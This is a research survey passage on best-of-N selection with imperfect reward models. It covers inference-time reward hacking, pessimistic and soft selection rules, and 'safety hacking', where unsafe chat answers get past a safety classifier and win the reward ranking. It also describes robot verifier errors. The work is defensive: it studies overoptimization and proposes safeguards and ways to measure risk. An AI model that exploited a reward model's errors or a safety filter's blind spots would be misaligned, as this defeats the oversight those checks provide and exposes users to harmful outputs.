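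### A limit that applies to every rule

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much true reward a system must lose because its reward model is imperfect. Their analysis covers one prompt at a time and uses three quantities:

- Regret is the shortfall in average true reward compared with some better way of producing answers, which they call the comparator.
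- The mean squared error, ε², is the average of (score − true reward)² over the generator's ordinary answers. Its square root, ε, is a typical error.
- Coverage, C, measures how much probability the generator gives to good answers. (This is a different quantity from the share of problems with a correct sample.) For each answer the comparator returns, take the number of times likelier it is under the comparator than under the generator, then average. If the comparator always returns one answer that the generator writes once in 100 tries, C is 100. A high C therefore means that good answers are rare.

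Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection rule, and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a problem on which the regret is at least

¼ · √(C·ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.025 when C is 100 and 0.25 when C is 10,000. More computation does not help, because the scores do not contain the missing information.

To see where √C comes from, suppose the verifier is exact except on a group of answers that the generator writes 1% of the time, where its scores are off by 0.1. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, so ε, its square root, is 0.01. But if the best answers belong to that group, the verifier's error on them is 0.1, which is √100 times ε. The beam search bound from He and colleagues contains the product of √C and ε for the same reason.

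### Why best-of-N can lose more as N grows

Best-of-N returns one of N ordinary draws, so selection can make an answer at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. The mean squared error over the returned answers is therefore at most N times ε², and the typical error is at most √N·ε. At ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 for 100 candidates and 1, the whole range of the reward, for 10,000.

For rewards between 0 and 1, and once N is large enough compared with C, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N's regret is at most a constant times

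C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²).

The part that shrinks with N is the risk that the sample contains nothing good enough, and the part that grows is the damage from the reward model's errors. Huang and colleagues also construct problems where the regret does grow this way, apart from logarithmic factors. For example, suppose that once in 10,000 tries the generator writes a worthless answer that the reward model scores a perfect 1. Such answers contribute only 0.01 to ε, but a pool of 10,000 candidates contains at least one of them 63% of the time.

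Choosing N well balances the two parts, but the regret can still be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If a better reward model reduced ε by a factor of 1,000, best-of-N's regret bound would shrink by a factor of only about 100. This is because N controls both how many good answers the search finds and how heavily it relies on the scores.

An important exception is when every answer is either right or wrong. The ideal comparator then returns only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the generator, so each correct answer becomes more likely by the same factor. In that case, best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches the general limit up to a logarithmic factor.

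### A rule with a separate setting for trust

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has one setting for the number of samples, N, and another, β, for how far to trust the scores. It works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find a cutoff t such that the average amount by which scores exceed t equals β. Answers below t count as zero in this average.
3. Draw answers again, and accept one with score s with probability (s − t)/(R − t), where R is the highest possible score. Never accept an answer below t.
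4. Return the first accepted answer. If N draws produce none, return one more ordinary draw.

Suppose ten answers score 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, with R = 1 and β = 0.1. The cutoff is 0.6, because the top four scores exceed it by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, an average of 0.1 across all ten. The rule accepts those four answers with probabilities of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. If new draws have the same spread of scores, the rule returns answers with those four scores about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. Best-of-N would always return the one that scored 1.0. At β = 0.01 the cutoff rises to 0.9, and only the top answer can pass.

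This rule can make an answer at most about R/β times as likely as in an ordinary draw, however large N is. At β = 0.1 the limit is ten times, compared with 10,000 times for best-of-10,000, so a rare overrated answer stays fairly rare. The rule maximizes the average score minus β times the χ² divergence, which is half the mean squared change in the answers' relative likelihoods. A similar rule that uses KL divergence weights answers by exp(s/β), and at β = 0.1 it could make an answer about 22,000 times as likely.

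With β near ε/√C, the rule's regret matches the general limit up to a constant factor, and the guarantee does not weaken as N grows. True reward can still fall as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it will not fall below it. Developers rarely know ε or C, so they have to find a good β by trial and error.

Huang and colleagues compared the rule with best-of-N at 8,192 candidates. On GSM8K, with Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini as the generator, accuracy changed by these percentages relative to a single answer:

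| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose at first and then fell below that of a single answer. The new rule's accuracy did not fall, but its final gain of 0.9% was no larger than the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N did at least as well as the new rule. On MATH and a part of MMLU, the new rule usually did better than best-of-N or about as well, though many of the differences were not statistically significant.

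The comparison also favored the new rule, because the researchers used the best β for the rule but ran best-of-N with all 8,192 candidates instead of the N that worked best. The results are therefore good evidence that the rule prevents a collapse, but not that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N. Huang and colleagues suspect that right-or-wrong benchmarks like these leave little room for improvement, as their theory predicts.

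### Choosing among the top answers at random

In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-N as a case of this curse and proposes hedging against it, for example with soft best-of-N, which draws N candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(λ·score).

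The setting λ controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. For ten answers that score 0.1 to 1.0 as before, the top answer has these chances:

| λ | Chance of returning the top answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% (all answers equally likely) |
| 2 | 21% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 50 | 99% |

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and λ. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which has only one. It draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson-distributed number, and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the best possible trade-off between average score and KL divergence.

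The tuning method, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy rewards to percentile ranks and calculates the setting at which the average true reward stops rising. For soft best-of-N, this is the λ at which rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the answers the rule would return, so favoring high ranks more strongly would not raise the average true reward. The true rewards can come from a stronger judge that is too expensive for everyday use, since calibration happens only once.

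The calculation assumes that the true reward has only one peak. The theorem Khalaf and colleagues state, which guarantees at most one turning point for any bounded true reward, is too strong. Gui and colleagues prove a more careful version, in which best-of-N's curve has no more turning points than the curve of average true reward against score rank, which can have several. Suppose the top 10% of answers by score are good, except those inside the top 0.1% but outside the top one-millionth. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 64% of the time with 10 candidates, 1% with 10,000 and nearly always with ten million. This example is extreme, but it shows that a calculation that assumes a single peak can miss a better setting.

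Khalaf and colleagues first tested hedging on 60,000 answers to one prompt. They made the proxy reward equal to the true reward except in the top 5% of scores, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. With about 50 candidates, the top-scoring answer comes from this faulty region 92% of the time. From that point onward, tuned soft best-of-N selected answers with roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-N did.

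A more realistic test used Gao and colleagues' design, with 44-million-parameter verifiers trained to imitate a larger gold model. When best-of-N's true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ reached the peak and stayed there. When higher proxy rewards always meant lower true rewards, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the verifier's scores.

Labeled answers can be used to find the best N as well as the best λ, and a smaller N saves compute. Gui and colleagues used half of their labeled data to detect when the top-ranked answers were worse than average and to limit N in those cases, then checked the limit on the other half. This limit worked about as well as a version of soft best-of-N. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) found that soft selection gave only a modest improvement.

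*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) points out that an earlier method of tuning N to the true reward's peak needs true-reward labels for every sampled answer and gives no measure of uncertainty. The paper's own method chooses N from logged data and uses confidence bounds meant to ensure that the choice does no harm.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

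InferenceTimePessimism and soft best-of-N use only the scores, so they treat a strange answer and an ordinary one alike if both score 0.9. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a method called caution that also uses the content of the answer:

1. The generator answers a set of practice prompts. These answers serve as examples of typical output, and nobody has to label them.
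2. A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activity as it reads those answers.
3. For each new candidate, the system measures how badly the predictor does. A large error suggests that the answer is unlike the typical ones.
4. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest adjusted score.

The idea reverses a technique called curiosity, which encourages a learning agent to explore by rewarding it for reaching situations it predicts badly. The predictor must not be too accurate. A more complex version had about half the prediction error of a simpler one but reached a peak accuracy of 80.3% on GSM8K, compared with 82.2% for the simpler version. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor also reproduces the activity for unusual answers, so it fails to flag them.

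They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator, OASST as the reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K's training problems, then tested the method on GSM8K's separate test problems, on MATH-500 and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
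|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and returning the most familiar answer worked best. The penalty helped there mainly by reducing the reward model's harmful influence.

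Much of the benefit seems to come from penalizing badly formatted answers. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number after four hash signs. In one problem, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was long, wrong and misformatted, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most answers contain the right result but some break the format, and the penalty filters those out. A short program could check the format directly, so a fairer test would compare caution with best-of-N after such a check.

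### The charge that earlier pessimism is too conservative

Yu and colleagues argue that Huang and colleagues' rule is too conservative because it limits every move away from the generator's ordinary output, including moves toward better answers. They add that the rule struggled to beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. (Adam Block is an author of both papers.) They also consider Khalaf and colleagues' improvement limited, probably because best-of-N already keeps KL divergence low unless N is enormous, so an extra KL penalty changes little.

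The criticism is reasonable, but the direct evidence is limited. Yu and colleagues compared caution with the χ² rule, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson only on GSM8K. The decline was smallest with caution, and combining it with the other rules gave about the same stability as caution alone.

Caution lowers the score of an unusual answer even if the answer is excellent. The paper's theory leaves out this drawback because it assumes that the true reward depends only on features found in typical answers, and that the reward model scores those features correctly. Under these assumptions, an unusual feature can never improve an answer, so penalizing it does no harm. Caution's advantage over best-of-N then grows at least as fast as √(log N). A problem that needs an unusual method would violate the first assumption.

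### Judging best-of-N by how often it wins

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question how the earlier theory measures success. For dialogue or creative writing, people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, but nobody observes a true numerical reward. Sriraman and Block therefore use the win rate, the probability that the returned answer beats an ordinary answer from the generator, with a tie counting as half a win.

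They measure the reward model's error in the same way, by how often it ranks a pair of ordinary answers differently from the true preference. This fits best-of-N better than mean squared error does, because doubling every score would change the squared error but not which answer best-of-N returns.

By this standard, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any rule can guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor. The result differs from Huang and colleagues' because an exceptional answer can raise the reward much more than it raises the win rate. Suppose an answer that beats 99% of the generator's output has a true reward of 0.2, and the best of 1,000 answers has a reward of 1. Returning the best answer instead multiplies the reward by five but raises the win rate by less than one percentage point. Whether best-of-N is good enough therefore depends partly on how much an exceptional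 answer is worth. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures agree up to a constant factor, and both analyses support using a well-tuned best-of-N.

Best-of-N still overoptimises at large N under this measure. The part of the regret bound due to the reward model's errors grows in proportion to N, because selection can make a misjudged answer up to N times as likely. To fix this, Sriraman and Block propose returning a random answer from the top N/M by score, with N/M rounded up. With M = 20 and 1,000 candidates, the rule picks one of the top 50. With 20 candidates or fewer, it is the same as best-of-N.

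This rule can make an answer at most about M times as likely, so its guarantee does not weaken as N grows. However, the answers it selects have a somewhat lower proxy reward. By the verifier's scores, a random pick from the top twentieth of a very large pool beats 97.5% of ordinary answers on average, compared with 99.9% for best-of-1,000. Sriraman and Block also prove that on some problems the χ² rule's win-rate regret is many times larger than their rule's, even with the best β.

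Many benchmarks compare answers with those of a stronger model instead of the generator's own. The guarantees still hold in that case, but they weaken in proportion to how much more likely some answers are under the stronger model than under the generator.

The paper is entirely theoretical, so it does not show that the new rule works better in practice. Sriraman and Block say that in experiments by Huang and colleagues, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the χ² rule or needed fewer samples. They concede that their rule may be too conservative, and they expect best-of-N to remain the usual choice when developers do not need performance to hold up as N grows.

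### What each rule needs, and what it gives up

| Rule | What the developer needs to set it well | Most that selection can multiply an answer's likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | The best N | N |
| InferenceTimePessimism | The highest possible score and a good β, which depends on the verifier's error and the rarity of good answers | About R/β |
| Soft best-of-N | Answers with true rewards, to tune λ | About λ, if scores are percentile ranks |
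| Random choice from the top N/M | A good M, which depends on the verifier's pairwise error and the rarity of good answers | About M |
| Caution | Typical answers to similar prompts and a penalty strength | N, but unusual answers rarely win |

All of these rules require judging how reliable the verifier is. Caution trains its predictor without labels, but choosing the penalty strength without labels is guesswork. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, accuracy was 72.5% with a weak penalty and 81.0% with a strong one.

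Some methods, including the early-stopping rule of Yano and colleagues, use the scores alone to set how much to trust them. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates how common extremely high scores are. It behaves more like best-of-N when they are rare and becomes more cautious when they are common. It outperformed fixed rules across tests in mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference. But scores alone cannot show whether the extremely high ones are deserved.

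Cautious selection rules do the most harm when the best answer is rare. Suppose the generator writes it once in 10,000 tries and the verifier correctly gives it the highest score. Best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. A rule that returns no answer more than 100 times as often as the generator writes it would return this one at most 1% of the time, however many candidates it draws. Raising the limit to 5,000 times could raise this to 50%, but a worthless answer that is equally rare and scores equally high could then be returned just as often.

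A rule that uses only scores cannot distinguish a rare correct answer from a wrong answer with an equally high score. Penalizing answers that look atypical for the generator can sometimes separate them, depending on why the correct answer is rare. If the generator seldom completes a long but familiar calculation without a slip, a correct solution may still look typical and keep its high score. If the answer depends on a method that the generator hardly ever uses, the penalty is likely to lower its score.

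A chat assistant loses little when its selection rule distrusts very high scores, because an answer in the top 1% is usually good enough. In a search for a new proof or an unusual design, a rare answer may be the only useful one, and a developer would do better to use the compute for a check that can confirm it.

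## Safety scores under best-of-N selection

Many chat systems use two verifiers in sequence. A safety model rejects candidates that seem harmful, then a reward model ranks the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies what happens when the safety model makes a few mistakes. It defines "safety hacking" as the system returning an unsafe answer that passed the safety model. This can happen even if the generator is not trying to get past the filter.

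### How 1% of the candidates can win most of the time

Suppose that of every 10,000 answers that pass the safety model, 100 are unsafe. Someone who checked passing answers at random would find 99% of them safe. But suppose the reward model favors the unsafe ones, perhaps because they give detailed help with a harmful request while the safe ones refuse. Unsafe answers make up 8 of the 10 highest scores and 40 of the top 100, and the other 60 lie among the remaining 9,900. Best-of-N then gives these results:

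| Passing candidates | Chance that the selected answer is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 100 | 27% |
| 1,000 | 64% |
| 10,000 | 80% |

With 1,000 candidates, the winner comes from the top 0.1% of scores 63% of the time, and four-fifths of the answers in that range are unsafe. The safety model's error rate is the same at every N, and a random choice among the passing answers would always be unsafe 1% of the time, so the whole increase in unsafe winners comes from the ranking.

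### The formal condition

For any score t, let a be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let b be the same probability for an unsafe draw. An unsafe answer must win if at least one scores above t and no safe one does. The probability of this is

(1 − a)^N − (1 − a − b)^N,

so the system returns an unsafe answer at least this often. If 1% of draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, then a is 0 and b is 0.01. The chance of an unsafe selection is then 63% with 100 candidates and 99% with 500.

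Wachi and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting an unsafe answer approaches 100% if the reward threshold t can rise with N so that the expected number of safe answers above it, N·a, shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones, N·b, grows without limit. This requires very high reward scores to be more common among the unsafe answers. Yano and colleagues' analysis of right and wrong answers depends on the same comparison between the upper tails of the two groups' scores.

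Best-of-N can still return unsafe answers when the safety model's average error is low. In one of the paper's constructions, the safety model rates a rare unsafe answer as safe, and the reward model scores it slightly higher than the only alternative. If the generator produces that answer once in 10,000 samples on average, the safety model's root-mean-square error is at most 0.01, yet best-of-30,000 returns the unsafe answer 95% of the time.

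The researchers also ran a simulation in which 39% of answers were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The unsafe answers that passed had a lower true reward than the safe ones (0.2 versus 0.8), but their scores had five times as much noise. As N increased from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. When both groups had the same noise, the unsafe share fell to zero by N = 32.

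### Tests with real safety and reward models

For a more realistic test, Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, filtered the answers, and one of two reward models, Beaver or Skywork, ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, decided which answers were actually unsafe. The table gives the share of returned answers that were unsafe and divides the figure for 256 candidates by cause:

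| Reward model | 1 candidate | 256 candidates | No safe answer passed | An unsafe answer outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

With 256 candidates, at least one safe answer almost always passed the filter, and most unsafe selections happened because the reward model ranked an unsafe answer above the safe ones. Beaver and Skywork ranked the same set of answers, but a larger search made the system less safe with Beaver and safer with Skywork. Among the answers that passed the filter, Beaver gave very high scores more often to unsafe answers, while Skywork gave them more often to safe ones. This pattern held for up to 256 candidates, but Skywork's advantage might not last in a much larger search.

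With Beaver and a different safety model, ShieldGemma, the unsafe share rose less, from 12.1% to 14.8%. These percentages exclude cases where no candidate passed the filter. The share of such cases fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, so a larger search also replaces some refusals with answers, some of them unsafe.

The safety and reward models were published models with natural errors, so the experiment shows that this failure can arise from ordinary components. But it gives little idea of how often the failure happens in a deployed chat system, because almost all the prompts were attempts to get harmful help and the generator was fairly small. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and if it wrongly flags the kind of long, detailed answer that Beaver rates well, part of the increase would be false positives.

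### Limiting how much the ranking can amplify

The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, applies the χ² rule from Huang and colleagues to the answers that pass the filter. It limits how far the final choice can depart from a random choice among them. Let κ be the share of passing answers that are unsafe, and let C be the average, over returned answers, of how many times likelier selection makes them. The chance of returning an unsafe answer is then at most

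κ + √((C − 1)·κ(1 − κ)).

With κ at 1% and C at 5, this is 21%, however many candidates the system draws. The rule keeps C below 1 + R/β, where R is the range of reward scores after the system cuts off extreme ones. A larger β means less trust in the reward model. In the simulation, the unsafe share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N with β = 1, but reached 15% at N = 8,192 with β = 0.02.

The rule cannot identify the unsafe answers, so it can also weaken a ranking that was helping to avoid them. With Skywork and 256 candidates, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N. Wachi and colleagues also recommend a better safety model and a reward model that gives its highest scores to safe answers.

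### Robots that choose among movements

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-N selection for robots using one such model, π0.5, in a simulator. They used 60 tasks from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a robot arm must handle objects without breaking safety constraints. The tasks fall into four groups: gripping objects by a safe part, working with a simulated person, avoiding obstacles on a table, and moving around a hand that holds an object. Difficulty ranges from standard scenes (L0) to situations absent from the benchmark's training data (L2).

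At each decision, the model proposes N short movements. The verifier simulates five control steps of each movement and scores it, weighting predicted safety and predicted progress equally. The robot carries out the movement with the highest score. This repeats up to 40 times per attempt.

The researchers tested three verifier errors. One added random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each direction, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the verifier's simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The errors affected only the predictions, and the arm that carried out the task moved normally. These are the results over 600 attempts per row:

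| Verifier | Candidates | Completed safely | Violated a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| No added error | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noise in positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, the robot was no less safe when it searched with a faulty verifier than when it did not search. But each error eliminated more than half of the reduction in violations that an accurate verifier achieved.

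In some groups of tasks, more search made results worse. On the L2 tasks with a simulated person, using a verifier that predicted too strong a response, going from 30 to 75 candidates lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The decline also appeared in a larger comparison with 18 attempts per task instead of 10. A similar decline on L0 obstacle tasks became weaker in the larger comparison. The researchers picked these groups after seeing the results, so the groups can't be used to estimate how often more search hurts. The average predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 candidates in both groups, so these declines do not fit the usual pattern in which the score rises while quality falls.

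The L0 obstacle tasks with noisy positions fit that pattern better. When the number of candidates increased from 30 to 75, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217. The number of safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50 attempts.

### Unsafe movements that look safe

The robot can choose an unsafe movement for two reasons. Sometimes the verifier predicts a violation, but the movement's progress score outweighs the penalty. A larger penalty would fix this. At other times the verifier fails to predict a violation, and no rule that uses only its predictions can detect the mistake.

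To count mistakes of the second kind, the researchers went back to saved decisions from the noisy-position runs. They discarded every movement with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress, the same filter-then-rank design as in the chat experiments. Unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that rise may come from 268 decisions that the five-candidate count left out because none of the candidates looked safe. In separate runs with the two arm errors, such choices rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 as the number of candidates grew.

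As in beam search, small risks add up over many decisions. If each decision had a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, an attempt with 40 decisions would have an 18% chance of including at least one unsafe decision.

### A modest gain from softer selection

The researchers also tried soft best-of-N, which picks at random but favors high scores, at several strengths. The best results for the two arm errors were:

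| Verifier error | Completed safely, best-of-75 | Completed safely, soft selection | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

With noisy positions, safe completion rose by only about one percentage point. Each completion rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. The true gains may also be smaller because the best strengths were chosen using the same attempts that produced these results.

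Refitting the weights on safety and progress worked less consistently. It helped slightly when the verifier predicted too strong a response, but worsened both safety and completion when the predicted response was too weak. With noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, apparently because the predicted violations were too unreliable to be useful. Actual violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

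Only the verifier's predictions changed, so the experiment is good evidence that errors in those predictions caused the loss of safety. It does not show how large such errors are in deployed robots, because the researchers chose the errors, tested one model and ran everything in a simulator.

### Measuring the risk of selected outputs

Developers usually measure safety on ordinary outputs, but best-of-N selection can make an output up to N times as likely as it is in an ordinary draw. If one draw in 1,000 is unsafe and passes the filter, the risk with 100 candidates can range from almost zero to 9.5%, depending on how the reward model ranks the unsafe answers. The average rate therefore gives only an upper limit on the risk, which is often too high to be useful when N is large.

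The effect of selection on safety scores matters for products that use several parallel runs to produce one answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a Pro setting that runs the same model with parallel compute. OpenAI generally treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for that setting, and tests the setting separately where it judges that parallel compute could materially change the risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations in the parallel setting. Parallel compute may not involve best-of-N, and if selection favors safe answers, the ordinary results may overstate the risk. But if the system selects answers by score, only a test of the selected answers can show whether the risk rises or falls.

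The most direct test is to run the whole system with the number of candidates it will use and have people label the answers it returns. If none of 300 returned answers is unsafe, the unsafe rate on similar prompts is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers with none unsafe. The safety model can't supply the labels, because it has already approved every returned answer.

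Wachi and colleagues' theory supports another test, in which people label only the high-scoring answers. For a given prompt and any score t, the chance of selecting an unsafe answer from N candidates is at most N·b + exp(−N·a), where a is the chance that a draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and b is the chance that it is unsafe, passes and scores above t. If a is 5% and b is 0.01%, the limit with 100 candidates is 0.01 + exp(−5), or about 1.7%. People need to label only about one draw in 20, and the same labels give limits for other values of N. With 1,000 candidates, for example, the limit at this threshold rises to 10%.

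Unsafe answers may be too rare to find by ordinary sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often they occur by sampling from a version of the model altered to produce harmful answers more often, then reweighting the results to reflect the original model. This gives the risk that a single sampled answer is harmful. To estimate the risk for an answer selected by best-of-N, developers would also have to record how the reward model scores the harmful answers.

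*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of robot verifiers, notes that published agreement rates come from verifiers that nobody has searched against. It proposes scoring a trained robot's behavior with both the verifier used in training and several that were not. Researchers could apply the same check to movements chosen by best-of-N selection, though it would miss any error that all the verifiers share.

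Labeled examples of optimized behavior can also improve a verifier. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained on a learned visual reward acted on the wrong object 5.3 percentage points more often than robots trained on a reward for completing the task. *CriticHack* then multiplied the visual reward by the score of a verifier trained on labeled robot behavior, some of it from robots already optimized against learned rewards. This raised success by 7.1 points and cut wrong-object failures by 4.4 points compared with the visual reward alone.
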